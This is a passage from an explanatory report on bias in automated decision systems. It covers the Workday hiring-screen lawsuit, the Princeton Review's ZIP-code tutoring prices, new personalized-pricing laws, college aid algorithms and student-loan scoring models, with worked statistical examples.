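Three more applicants joined Mobley as named plaintiffs and added new claims. In March 2026, HR Dive reported, Lin held that the federal law against age discrimination in employment protects job applicants as well as employees. She also threw out some of the new claims but let the plaintiffs rewrite them. Workday then attacked the rewritten complaint, and Lin ruled on June 22. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, summarize the result:

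- The claims under California's civil rights law survived. Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, so Lin held that the law can cover its conduct there even when the applicant lives elsewhere. Workday is also answerable for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers are liable.
- Jill Hughes's disability claim survived. She alleges that hiring software can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave or a pattern of treatment and recovery, and screen people out because of them. HR Dive adds that Hughes has asthma and is a cancer survivor.
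- Lin dismissed a race claim by FaithLinh Rowe, who is Asian American. Rowe had not asked permission to add it, and Lin did not rule on whether it had merit.
- Lin also struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same procedures to hire its own staff. The plaintiffs had no permission to add that either.

The proxy Hughes alleges is the same kind that hurt Maria. A gap in a work history may come from an illness or from months spent caring for a parent, and the score falls in either case.

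No class action exists yet, although ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* reported that a judge had given the go-ahead for one. In early July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age law, according to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Law360's running list of news about the case. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs asked for class status in September. If they get it, the suit will cover everyone in the defined groups without each person having to join.

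Their request, which lawyers at Duane Morris discussed in the firm's *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, contains the first statistics in the case. The plaintiffs' experts found that Black applicants' rejections exceeded the expected number by more than 18 standard deviations, and women's by more than 15. The plaintiffs also say that many rejections came very soon after the application, often at night or on weekends.

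A disparity of 18 standard deviations rules out chance, but it can reflect a small or large gap depending on the number of applicants. Suppose employers reject about 80% of applicants, who are split evenly between two groups. With a million applicants, a gap of 1.4 percentage points in the rejection rates would reach 18 standard deviations. With 10,000 applicants, the gap would have to be about 14 points. The figure also doesn't identify the cause of the gap, which could be the score, recruiters or differences in the jobs people applied for.

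On November 10 Workday asked Lin to deny class status and to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a small news site's summary of the two filings, says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyze age, because the data contained no ages. If that is accurate, the age claim, which involves the most people, has the least statistical support so far. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

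### Workday's reply that customers decide

Workday denies the allegations. In a statement in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, the company said its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and its customers "maintain full control" of hiring. It also said the technology looks only at qualifications and that the company tests it rigorously for bias.

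This reply is clearly right that employers choose whether to switch on the AI features, and many haven't. The City of Baltimore said by email that it uses Workday without AI résumé screening, and Baltimore County and the University of Maryland system gave similar answers. Workday says most of its customers have never used the skills-matching feature, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). A rejection email from a Workday address therefore doesn't show that any AI scored the applicant.

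According to Bot Mutiny's report on the November filings, the plaintiffs' written statements cover 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not, and applicants describe the same rejection or silence from both groups. This is a fair objection to treating a long run of rejections as evidence of a biased score. It is a weaker answer to the experts' statistics, which depend on comparing rejection rates rather than counting complaints.

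The argument that employers have "full control" is weaker, because they may not use it. A recruiter who can open every application but opens only those graded "strong" or "good" leaves everyone else without review. The claim that the technology looks only at qualifications is also weak, because a college, a graduation date or an unbroken work history can look like a qualification and still be a proxy for a protected trait.

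It is unknown whether the grades or the recruiters determined the disputed rejections, and the answer probably differs from one employer to the next. Records of who opened which file, and when, would settle much of the question, as would comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff between two grades. Suppose employers interview 12% of the people who barely earned a "good" and 1% of those who just missed it. The two groups have almost the same skills, so the grade in effect determines who gets an interview. If the rates are 12% and 11%, recruiters are probably reading applications from both groups and judging for themselves.

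In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday doesn't have to give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protects the data because the company's lawyers had curated them (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The ruling doesn't reveal what the tests found, but it leaves Workday free to tell the public that it tests its products rigorously while nobody outside the company can check the results.

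### The suit against Eightfold

In a January 2026 suit, applicants accuse Eightfold AI, another hiring platform, of compiling credit reports on them and using the reports to rank them, The Spokesman-Review reports. Their claim rests on the Fair Credit Reporting Act rather than on bias. The act requires companies to check such information for accuracy, disclose it to the person concerned and correct disputed data.

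If the law applies, applicants could ask to see what a company holds on them and correct it, without having to prove that a score treats one group worse than another. That might have been enough for someone like Maria, whose gap had a good explanation. These are also allegations, and it is unknown how much review the rejected applicants got.

### Testing a learned score

An employer can check a score for bias before anyone sues, using the same paired test that finds hidden rules. The test needs more pairs here, because a proxy may move the score by only a few points and a general-purpose language model may score the same résumé slightly differently each time.

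The number of pairs a tester needs depends on how much the score varies when the same résumé is scored repeatedly. If the standard deviation is 5 points, a tester needs about 44 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point penalty at the usual 5% significance level, and about 390 to detect a one-point penalty. Even one point matters when recruiters read only the top of the list. In the earlier example of groups A and B, a one-point penalty would reduce the share of group B who score at least 60 from 16% to under 14%.

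The paired résumés should differ in more than the name, because a model that ignores names may still respond to a college or a hobby. The Amazon case suggests better pairs, such as "women's chess club captain" against "chess club captain", or a women's college against a mixed one with similar entry standards. Such tests find only the proxies that somebody thought of, and few people would have thought of the verb "executed". The employer should therefore also run a real set of past applications through the program and compare how many men and women, or older and younger applicants, end up among the 300 that a recruiter would read. Average scores for the whole list can hide a large gap in that top group.

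## Pricing tutoring by ZIP code

Proxies can affect prices as well as hiring scores, even when the software only looks up a number. In 2015 The Princeton Review, a US test-preparation company, sold online tutoring for the SAT, a standardized college admissions test. Its website asked for a ZIP code, then automatically quoted a price without review. Customers in different places saw different prices for the same package.

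### How four students collected the prices

Christian Haigh, a Harvard undergraduate, came across the price differences while researching for a class called "Data Science to Save the World". According to ProPublica, a US investigative news organization, Haigh had first checked whether hotel prices depended on where a customer booked from, and found little. He then turned to websites that required a ZIP code, because he suspected they might use it to discriminate.

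The web address of each price page ended in the ZIP code, so changing those five digits brought up the price for another place. Vafa, Haigh and colleagues, in *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service*, describe a program that did this for 32,989 ZIP codes on August 8 and 9, 2015, and saved every page. They chose the cheapest of the three packages that came with a human tutor, and found three prices for the same 24 hours of tutoring:

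| Price | Price per hour | ZIP codes | Share of ZIP codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,760 | $115 | 24,492 | 74.2% |
| $3,000 | $125 | 5,971 | 18.1% |
| $3,240 | $135 | 2,526 | 7.7% |

The prices mostly followed regions. Every ZIP code in 31 states got the lowest price, and every one in Maine, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Vermont got the highest. Some boundaries are harder to explain. Greenwich, Connecticut, where the median household income was $130,075, got the middle price, while New York City generally got the top one. In Binghamton, in upstate New York, two ZIP codes got a price of $2,760 and two others $3,000. The students wrote that they did not know why the prices differed.

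### Who lived in the higher-priced areas

The students did not study race or income. ProPublica's journalists improved on the students' program and collected prices for all three packages in July and August 2015. In *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, Larson, Mattu and Angwin focus on the most expensive package, Premier, which had four prices from $6,600 to $8,400. They matched these prices to census data for 26,892 areas that roughly correspond to ZIP codes. They left out another 6,252 areas, about 19% of the total, because the data were missing or had large sampling errors.

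Asians were 1.8 times as likely as non-Asians to live in an area with one of the higher prices.

This figure is easy to misread as a difference in price. In *Investigation Plan*, a 2019 proposal to revisit the case, Sweeney says at one point that Asians were likely to pay almost twice as much as other groups. But the highest price, $8,400, was only 27% more than the lowest, $6,600. The figure also doesn't mean that most of the people facing higher prices were Asian. ProPublica reported that Asians made up a little over 8% of the population in the higher-priced areas, compared with 4.9% of the US population.

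Larson and colleagues also compared prices by income. People in areas with a median household income above $73,632 were 2.05 times as likely to face a higher price as people in all other areas. That cut-off is one standard deviation above the average for all areas, so the "lower-income" group includes many places with incomes above the national median of $53,046.

### Splitting the results by income

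The two ratios suggest an innocent explanation. If the company charged more in richer places, and Asians tended to live in richer places, Asians would face higher prices more often even though race played no separate part. One can test this by comparing Asians and non-Asians who live in areas with similar incomes. In this invented example, income explains the whole gap:

| Areas | Asians facing a higher price | Non-Asians facing a higher price | Rate ratio |
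|---|---|---|---|
| Richer | 320 of 800 (40%) | 1,200 of 3,000 (40%) | 1.0 |
| Poorer | 20 of 200 (10%) | 700 of 7,000 (10%) | 1.0 |
| All | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 1,900 of 10,000 (19%) | 1.8 |

In this example, the overall ratio is 1.8, as in the real data, but only because 80% of Asians live in richer areas, compared with 30% of non-Asians. Within each row, the two groups face higher prices equally often.

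The gap remained in the real data when Larson and colleagues split the areas at the national median income, with a ratio of 1.4 in the richer half and 2.2 in the poorer half. This split is crude, since areas with median incomes of $55,000 and $150,000 both count as richer, and finer bands might have reduced the 1.4 ratio further. The 2.2 ratio is much harder to attribute to income, because the gap was larger among the poorer areas than in the country as a whole.

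Flushing, a neighborhood in Queens, New York, shows how this could happen. In one of its ZIP codes 70.5% of residents were Asian and the median household income was $41,884. The site quoted $8,400 there, which is about a fifth of that income, while residents of affluent neighborhoods in Dallas saw $6,600. Westminster, California, is another example. Half its residents were Asian, its median income was below that of most places, and its price was $7,200. (ProPublica's article calls this the second-highest price, but its own price list has two higher ones.)

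The national gap most likely arose because the company set high prices for regions where many Asians live. Within New York City, it charged everyone the same price, so a family in Flushing paid no more than a family in a rich part of Manhattan, and the ratio between Asians and non-Asians in the city alone would be exactly 1. New York City alone does not account for the national gap, since Larson and colleagues got consistent results when they repeated the analysis without the city.

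Splitting the data by price region would therefore make the gap disappear within every region, but that would be a poor defense of the prices. The company drew the regions itself, so a better defense would have to show that it had a good reason to draw them as it did.

### Residents, buyers and sales

Both studies recorded the prices the site offered but had no sales data, so nobody outside the company knows how many people bought a package at each price or whether Asian customers paid more on average. Vafa and colleagues point out that a customer could perhaps avoid a higher price by entering a ZIP code from a cheaper area, although only someone who knew that prices varied would think to try it.

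The census figures also describe everyone in an area, including people with no interest in the SAT. If the families who buy tutoring differ from their neighbors, the ratio among buyers could be higher or lower than 1.8. The split by income has the same problem because it uses the income of the area rather than of each family. An area below the national median still contains some rich households, and those may be the ones that spend thousands of dollars on tutoring.

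### The company's reply

The Princeton Review told ProPublica in a statement that its prices reflected the costs of running its business and "the competitive attributes of the given market". Although it sold the service as "24-hr Online Tutoring", the company said that tutors worked one-on-one with students, in person or online, and typically lived in the same areas as the students. Prices therefore followed those of local tutors, which vary by location like the prices of gasoline, rent or eggs.

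The company also objected to the word discrimination. It said higher-priced areas would also have more finance workers, journalists, people who tend to vote Democratic and members of any other group concentrated in places like New York City. It called the differences in impact "incidental" and said that treating them as discrimination misconstrued the word's literal, legal and moral meaning.

The argument about costs is the strongest part of this reply. Vafa and colleagues had assumed that online customers everywhere draw on the same pool of tutors, so location should not affect the cost. That assumption is wrong if the tutors were local. But the company published no figures, and its prices give some reason for doubt. Every package included 24 hours of tutoring, yet between the cheapest areas and New York City, the price rose by $20 an hour for the basic package and $75 an hour for Premier.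 Premier tutors may well cost more everywhere, but the company would have to show that the regional gap in pay was nearly four times as large for them as for basic tutors.

A company could also justify regional prices by competition, since it can charge more in a city where it has few rivals, even if its costs there are no higher. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2012 that the office-supply chain Staples appeared to set online prices by a customer's distance from a rival's store, so people in lower-income ZIP codes saw higher prices.

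The company was right that higher prices in big cities fall more heavily on any group concentrated there. This explains the disparate impact but doesn't refute it. Race is also a protected trait, unlike working as a journalist.

### A price list, not AI

The evidence does not support describing this case as AI or "dynamic" pricing, though people sometimes cite it as an example. Software that looks up a ZIP code in a list could produce every price the two teams recorded, and neither team found a learned model. ProPublica distinguished the company's large pricing regions from algorithms that make real-time decisions about individual visitors. Hamilton (2015) made the same distinction in the Fortune article *These students are twice as likely to get gouged*.

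No one showed that the prices changed over time. The students first collected prices in March 2015, and the August prices were consistent with them. Unlike pricing by ZIP code, the model behind a college's aid offer may use dozens of facts about one student.

By 2019 the website worked differently. Sweeney found that it seemed to infer a visitor's location from the computer's IP address, and that it once showed different prices for the same service in two browsers on the same computer. She could not tell why the prices differed, and it is unknown whether the website still used the regional prices of 2015.

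### What a check before launch could have found

As with the age limit alleged at iTutorGroup, checking outputs one at a time would not have revealed the problem, because an output such as "Flushing, $8,400" matches the price list. Someone had to review the whole list before the site went live.

A reviewer with a map of prices would also have needed census data on race and income, which are free, to see who lived in each region. ProPublica added these data from outside the company, and the company could have done the same before it sold any packages. It is unknown whether anyone there tried.

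With that table, a reviewer could have calculated the ratio of 1.8 and sorted the areas to find the strangest cases. A search for poor areas with the highest price and rich areas with the lowest would have turned up Flushing and parts of Dallas. Binghamton would have stood out in a list of cities with more than one price. For each place, the reviewer could have asked whoever set the prices for evidence of what tutors cost there.

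The answers might have justified some of the differences. If they didn't, the company could have moved a boundary or set one national price for online tutoring. The average quote for the basic package across all ZIP codes was $2,840, only $80 more than the lowest price. Charging everyone that amount would probably have reduced revenue, because the expensive ZIP codes include densely populated places like New York City, but the figure is a starting point for estimating what equal prices would cost the company.

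### Laws on personalized pricing

The prices were generally legal in 2015. ProPublica explained that US law prohibits unintentional discrimination in housing and employment, but that this did not apply to online tutoring prices. Legislators have since written rules on "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to charge customers different prices. These rules mostly concern the data used to set a price, so a regional price list can comply even if it disproportionately affects one racial group.

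Since November 10, 2025, New York has required sellers that use "personalized algorithmic pricing" to state next to the price, "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Under the definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 349-A Pricing* (2025), it is doubtful that the 2015 website would have needed this notice. Looking up a price by ZIP code fits the law's broad definition of an algorithm. But personal data means anything that someone could reasonably link to a specific consumer or device, and a ZIP code that thousands of people share may not qualify. The law also covers only pricing that "fluctuates dependent on conditions", which poorly describes a price list that stayed the same from March to August. A seller that ignores a warning from the attorney general risks a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

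In June 2026, the state legislature passed a stricter bill, the One Fair Price Act, which would ban surveillance pricing altogether. Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31 to act on it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). The bill's definition of surveillance pricing no longer requires a price to fluctuate, which removes one obstacle to covering ZIP code pricing. But the bill excludes location data that a consumer knowingly provides and a seller uses "to assess local supply and demand conditions" (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2025). The company would have had a good argument for this exemption in 2015, because customers typed in their own ZIP codes and it said its prices reflected local markets. A site that infers location from an internet address, as the 2019 version seemed to do, would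 have a weaker argument, because customers have not knowingly provided their location.

The New York City Council passed its own ban on November 12, 2026, by 44 to 5, as Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* reported. Frankfurt Kurnit's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026) notes that the ban has a similar exception for location data used to assess supply, demand or market conditions. The mayor has said he will sign the bill, which would take effect a year later.

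Three other states passed laws in 2026. Maryland's covers large food retailers and food delivery services, and New Jersey's covers groceries and related products, so neither applies to tutoring. Connecticut's comes closer because, from July 2027, it will ban surveillance pricing by retail sellers and require many other online businesses to disclose it, according to National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*. Its definition of surveillance pricing includes prices customized for a group of consumers, which could describe everyone in a ZIP code. The company could argue that a ZIP code is not personal data, or that it was charging a genuine market price, which is exempt from the disclosure rule.

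The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the U.S. consumer protection agency, has no general power to ban personalized pricing. It began studying the practice in 2024 and published its staff's initial findings in January 2025. *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025), a commentary by the law firm BCLP, notes that the staff's research paper discussed only hypothetical uses. The study gives little idea of how often sellers set prices this way. The FTC never issued a final report and has announced a new study, according to National Law Review's *FTC to Launch New Study on Personalized Pricing*.

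In August 2026 the agency also proposed a policy under which sellers should disclose personalized prices wherever consumers wouldn't expect them. Its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) treats regional differences in market conditions as an ordinary reason for prices to vary. It says that consumers expect to see the same price as anyone else "at the same place and time", a standard the 2015 website met within each ZIP code. But it also says that online shoppers expect the price that anyone else browsing to the same listing would see. Families in Flushing and Dallas could open the same listing and see prices $1,800 apart, so a lawyer could cite the proposal either to defend the website's pricing or to challenge it.

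## Setting student aid and loan terms by model

Many US colleges set a separate price for each student, whereas the Princeton Review quoted the same price to everyone in a ZIP code. The colleges publish a high tuition, then offer admitted students discounts as scholarships or grants. At private colleges, the average discount for first-time, full-time students exceeds 56%, according to Rethinking65's *Colleges Know How Much Families Are Willing to Pay. Here's How*, a copy of a May 2025 New York Times article.

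Enrollment algorithms help set these discounts in two steps. First, a model predicts how likely each admitted student is to enroll under each possible aid offer. Then college staff or a second program chooses the offers that best serve a goal, such as maximizing tuition revenue or enrollment.

### Predicting who will enroll

Much of what is publicly known about the method comes from *Enrollment algorithms are contributing to the crises of higher education*, a 2021 Brookings paper by Alex Engler, a fellow at the US think tank. Vendors and colleges publish few details, so Engler relied on software trainings, vendors' documents and interviews with developers.

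First, a college or its vendor gathers past applicants' records, including their grades, test scores, home addresses, family finances and aid offers, and often how many of the college's emails they opened. A program then uses these records to fit a formula that predicts whether an applicant will enroll. Vendors most often mention logistic regression, the type of formula that produced Maria Novak's score of 27. Because the aid offer is one of the inputs, staff can change it for a new student and see how the predicted chance of enrolling changes.

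The predictions are not very accurate for any one student. About 80% of applicants apply to at least three colleges, and the model has no data on what the other colleges will offer. Predictions for a whole class are much more accurate. If 1,000 students each have a 40% chance of enrolling and decide independently, the college can expect about 400 of them, and 19 times out of 20 the number will be between about 370 and 430. A college can therefore fill its class and meet its budget even if the model is often wrong about individual students.

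### Choosing the offers

In this invented example, tuition is $30,000 and a college is choosing between a $10,000 grant and a $5,000 grant for each of two admitted students. Expected revenue is what the student would pay multiplied by the chance that the student enrolls.

| Student | Grant | Student pays | Chance of enrolling | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | $20,000 | 0.40 | $8,000 |
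| A | $5,000 | $25,000 | 0.36 | $9,000 |
| B | $10,000 | $20,000 | 0.40 | $8,000 |
| B | $5,000 | $25,000 | 0.25 | $6,250 |

The smaller grant brings in more from Student A, and the larger one more from Student B. If both enroll, A pays $5,000 a year more than B because A reacts less to price. A may have better grades or a poorer family than B, but neither fact changes the calculation unless it affects the chance of enrolling.

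The smaller grant brings in more expected revenue whenever the student's chance of enrolling at the higher price is above 0.32, since 0.32 × $25,000 is $8,000, the expected revenue from the larger grant. If a student's true chance is 0.30 but the model estimates 0.34, the student will get the smaller grant, so a prediction error of 0.04 can cost someone $5,000 a year.

The result also depends on the college's goal. Suppose the college subtracts $12,000 a year for the cost of teaching each extra student. Its expected net revenue from B is then $3,200 with the larger grant (0.40 × $8,000) and $3,250 with the smaller one (0.25 × $13,000), so B gets the smaller grant too. If the college wants as many students as possible and can afford only one large grant, B should get it, because the extra $5,000 raises B's chance of enrolling by 15 percentage points and A's by only 4.

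Price may matter little to a student because the family is rich, the college is close to home or the student applied nowhere else. Jack Neill of the analytics firm HelioCampus said in Government Technology's *Amid Tightening Budgets, Data Drives Financial Aid Strategy* that the useful predictors are often not the traditional ones. His examples were the student's high school and distance from the university. Either could be a proxy for race, as a ZIP code can.

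### Who reviews a student's price

When Engler wrote in 2021, college staff usually did the second step by hand. Working with consultants, they might propose giving $5,000 to the bottom third of admitted students by grades and test scores, $10,000 to the middle third and $15,000 to the top third. They ran this plan through the prediction model to estimate the resulting class and revenue, then changed the amounts and tried again. Because they had only days or weeks to decide, they could compare far fewer plans than an optimization algorithm, which can compare thousands. Engler called the use of such algorithms "emerging" and named one vendor, Othot, whose product minimized aid while maintaining enrollment by default.

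Staff who choose a plan by hand use the model as advice, but they are choosing a schedule of awards for the whole class. That is design work, like choosing the cut-off at Maria's employer. According to Engler, staff could also adjust an individual offer, for example because they especially wanted the student. If someone considers a student's offer this way before it goes out, the model's output is advisory for that student. If the amount comes straight from the schedule, nobody has reviewed the price, even if an admissions officer read the application closely.

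Families can sometimes negotiate an offer after they receive it, but this is an appeal rather than a review. US students have no legal right to have a person review such a decision, law professor Salil Mehra told the trade publication Higher Ed Dive.

### The University of Washington scholarship

The University of Washington used algorithms for both steps in 2018. Aulck, a researcher who worked on the project, gives a detailed account in *Leveraging large-scale educational data to examine the freshman experience using machine learning* (2019). The project covered a merit scholarship for first-year students from other US states, who pay higher tuition than residents. Outside consultants had previously set the awards.

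The team had data on 72,589 applicants from 2014 to 2017. It trained its prediction model on about 80% of them and tested it on the rest. It then ranked the 9,479 students admitted in 2017 by academic record and split them into 20 equal groups. Everyone in a group would get the same award, and no group could get less than a group with weaker records. The university also capped the total budget and set a target for the share of students who would receive an award.

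A plan was therefore a list of 20 amounts, and the team used a genetic algorithm to search for the best one. The program began with 1,000 random lists, used the prediction model to estimate how many students would enroll under each, and penalized lists that broke the university's limits. It kept the best 10% and made new lists by swapping sections between them and randomly changing some amounts. After 20 rounds, the team applied the best list to the students admitted in 2018.

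The program favored smaller scholarships. The scholarship's managers had set a minimum award of somewhere between 8% and 12% of tuition, but after seeing the early results they cut it in half, which created a new tier worth 4% to 8%.

Yield, the share of admitted students who enroll, rose to 14.8%. Engler gives the previous figure as 12.1%, while Aulck gives 10% to 12% for the four earlier years. Aulck reports that hundreds more students enrolled and the university gained millions of dollars a year in tuition.

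The study had no control group, and Aulck writes that a controlled experiment or similar work would be needed to establish how much of the increase the new awards caused. A later chapter of the dissertation compares students just above and just below the points in the ranking where the award changed, who should be almost identical apart from the money. Most of these comparisons found no significant effect on enrollment, with weak evidence of an effect among lower-ranked students. They could have missed a modest effect, and the estimates varied with the method. But if a larger award rarely changed a student's decision to enroll, the new schedule may not explain much of the rise in yield. It would still have saved the university money on each student who got a smaller award.

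The model did not use race or gender, although Aulck acknowledges that geography, income and academic record could carry some of the same information. The scholarship's managers were responsible for checking for demographic imbalances after the program had finished. Aulck describes no review of individual students' award amounts, so apparently there was none.

### Vendors' claims and Engler's inferences

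Engler counted at least 700 US institutions that used vendors for such algorithms in 2021. The vendors advertised their results in case studies. Othot claimed that the New Jersey Institute of Technology had enrolled 173 more first-year students without a corresponding rise in aid. EAB, a large consulting firm, took credit for a 33% increase in net tuition revenue at Aster University, where the average discount fell from about 22% to about 16%.

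These are marketing claims, and the figures don't show what would have happened without the product. In the EAB figures, lower aid can't have been the main source of the gain. Cutting the discount from 22% to 16% raises what the college keeps from 78% to 84% of its published tuition, an increase of about 8%. The rest of the 33% gain must have come from more students or higher tuition.

There is good evidence that vendors sold these products as a way to spend less on aid, and that the one university with a published account moved to smaller awards. Engler's concerns about debt, dropout and race go beyond this evidence. Engler reasons that students with less aid borrow more, which makes them less likely to graduate. Engler cites a study that found an extra $1,000 in unsubsidized loans reduced low-income students' likelihood of graduating by over 5%, but that study measured the effect of loans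 in general. Engler had no data comparing students whose aid was set with an algorithm to similar students elsewhere, and says the data needed to confirm these harms are not public.

The argument about race depends on how applicants respond to aid. If a model estimates that extra aid does less to persuade Black applicants than white ones, the second step will tend to offer them less, as it did with Student A. Engler suggests that this could happen, perversely, because Black applicants might need more money before an offer made any difference to them. The disparity might not appear, though, because rich students may also be unresponsive to aid, and the model would then cut their awards too. Engler writes that nobody can know which pattern holds at a given college without auditing its data and model.

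EAB rejects the claim that algorithms reduce aid. In *Why Colleges Use Data Analytics to Inform Financial Aid Strategy*, a post on the firm's website, Schraeder (2022) argues that algorithms are more likely to encourage increases, because more aid can raise both enrollment and revenue. That is true of Student B, but the effect on a college's total aid spending depends on how many of its applicants resemble B, and Schraeder gives no figures. Schraeder also writes that the methods "only inform, not dictate the policy".

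Others gave more specific replies in Higher Ed Dive. Nathan Mueller of EAB said the firm advises colleges not to base aid on signs of interest such as campus visits, even though they help predict enrollment. This would keep students from paying more because they showed interest. Wes Butterfield of Ruffalo Noel Levitz, another consulting firm, said colleges can factor students' likelihood of graduating into aid plans. Susan Gross, who ran enrollment at the New Jersey institute, said of its software, "It's not telling us what to do".

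The replies plausibly describe how colleges choose a plan, but they don't show that anyone looks at the price a particular student will get. Engler also doubts that staff always know enough about data to challenge the tools they use.

### Use and scrutiny in 2025 and 2026

Government Technology reports that more than 60% of institutions now use analytics to inform financial aid, citing a 2024 survey report by the education technology association EDUCAUSE. That figure includes colleges that only forecast their spending, so it does not show how many use a model to set individual prices.

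The company EAB advertises using up to 200 variables to set a student's price, and it has data on more than 350 client institutions, according to a New York Times report that the House Judiciary Committee posted as *Republicans Demand Information From Firms That Help Set College Prices* (2025). In October 2025 the Republican chairs of the House and Senate judiciary committees and their antitrust subcommittees wrote to EAB and other companies. Their letter to EAB (Grassley, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) asked how its algorithms work, which data train them and which colleges use them.

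The lawmakers were worried about collusion. The law bars colleges that compete for the same students from agreeing on prices, and the lawmakers argued in the letter that colleges may break the same law if they follow recommendations that draw on one another's confidential data. Mueller had already told Higher Ed Dive that EAB builds a different model for each college. Georgia Nugent, who had led two colleges that were clients of the consulting firms, told the Times that "we didn't just blindly take what the algorithm said". Her account suggests that those two colleges, at least, treated the algorithm's output as advice when choosing a plan.

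In September 2026, the House education committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, for information on how colleges use AI in admissions and scholarship selection, according to Mitchell (2026) in *House Ed Committee Investigates How AI Affects College Admissions*.

### What falling average prices can show

Average net tuition, the price after scholarships and other discounts, has fallen since 2019–20 after adjusting for inflation, according to research by Phillip Levine of Brookings that Higher Ed Dive reported in 2026. This suggests that algorithms have not led colleges to cut aid across the board. For students with a family income of $85,000, the price fell by 9.6% at leading public universities, to $24,400. Students with a family income of $45,000 saw double-digit declines at every type of four-year college. Even for students with a family income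 of $250,000, the price at private colleges that depend on tuition fell by 15.8%, to $37,900.

This is evidence against the claim that enrollment algorithms have made college more expensive for the average student, though prices might have fallen further without them. An average also shows little about what individual students pay. Suppose Student A pays $25,000 and Student B pays $20,000. If A's price stays the same and B's falls to $16,000, the average drops by 9%, from $22,500 to $20,500, while the gap between them grows from $5,000 to $9,000.

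Owens (2025), the chair of a House education subcommittee, said that one student may pay tens of thousands of dollars more than a similarly qualified classmate. Levine's averages cannot show whether this is true. Testing it would require comparing the offers that one college made to students with similar finances and grades.

Levine's account of pricing in Brookings' *Financial aid for students without financial need* helps explain how a tool could raise revenue for one college while prices fell overall. Levine describes colleges that offer discounts to attract students from richer families. The first college to do so gains revenue, but its rivals copy it, and most of the gain may be "competed away". A vendor's case study could therefore be accurate for an early customer but a poor guide to what happens once most colleges have bought similar software.

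### Earnest's school variable and immigration rule

A college can affect what its graduates pay for a loan as well as for the degree. On July 10, 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The settlement document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, contains the allegations against Earnest. The company denies them, denies breaking any law and says it settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation.

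Until September 2017, Earnest's score for people refinancing student loans included the cohort default rate, a federal measure of how often a college's former students default on their loans. Suppose two nurses have the same income and have never missed a payment, but 4% of borrowers from one nurse's college default and 12% from the other's. The second nurse gets a lower score, and perhaps a higher interest rate, because more borrowers from that college defaulted. The attorney general alleged that this variable penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, but the settlement does not give the size of the gap.

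The announcement presents this as a case about AI models, which the settlement defines to include any algorithmic program Earnest used for automated lending decisions. The settlement describes the refinancing model as a scorecard whose variables and weights people selected. Such a scorecard does not require machine learning, and neither does an age limit like the one alleged at iTutorGroup.

Earnest also had a knock-out rule that, until June 30, 2023, automatically rejected non-citizens without permanent residence (a green card). The rule applied before applicants had submitted a full application, so nobody assessed whether they could repay, and nobody reviewed the rejections. The attorney general alleged that the rule created a risk of discrimination by national origin.

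The refinancing score was different because, until 2018, underwriters (the employees who assess loan applications) could override the recommended decision or price. The company's written policy required a senior officer or committee to approve exceptions, but in practice underwriters used their own discretion. The score was therefore advisory for applications that an underwriter considered. It is not known how many applications underwriters considered, or how much review there was after 2018.

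The attorney general also objected to the overrides. Earnest had no written policy on when to make them and no practice of recording them. An underwriter could, for instance, give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. Earnest then allegedly designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate refinancing decisions that it had never checked for bias.

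Rejected applicants would have had trouble discovering any of this. US law requires a lender to give specific reasons for a rejection, and Earnest's employees chose them from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out education variables, so employees picked another reason. An applicant whose college had lowered the score could receive a letter citing a different problem and waste time trying to fix it. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had rejected the applicant, without being able to see how it had reached that result.

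Under the settlement, Earnest may not use the cohort default rate or a college's rank in its models, and it must drop the green card rule. It must test its models and knock-out rules for discrimination every year, keep records of its underwriters' decisions for at least four years, and ensure its stated reasons are accurate. The law firm Frost Brown Todd, in *Disparate impact discrimination in AI underwriting alleged against student loan company*, describes the case as an example of states acting while the federal government does less.

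### Tests of Upstart's education variables

Upstart, an online lending platform, uses machine learning to predict whether borrowers will default or repay early, based partly on where they went to college. In *Educational Redlining* (2020), the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded that Upstart charged borrowers who had attended a historically Black or Hispanic-serving college more than otherwise similar borrowers who had gone elsewhere. Upstart disputed the findings. In December 2020 it agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, to give the law firm Relman Colfax access to the underlying data so it could test the model.

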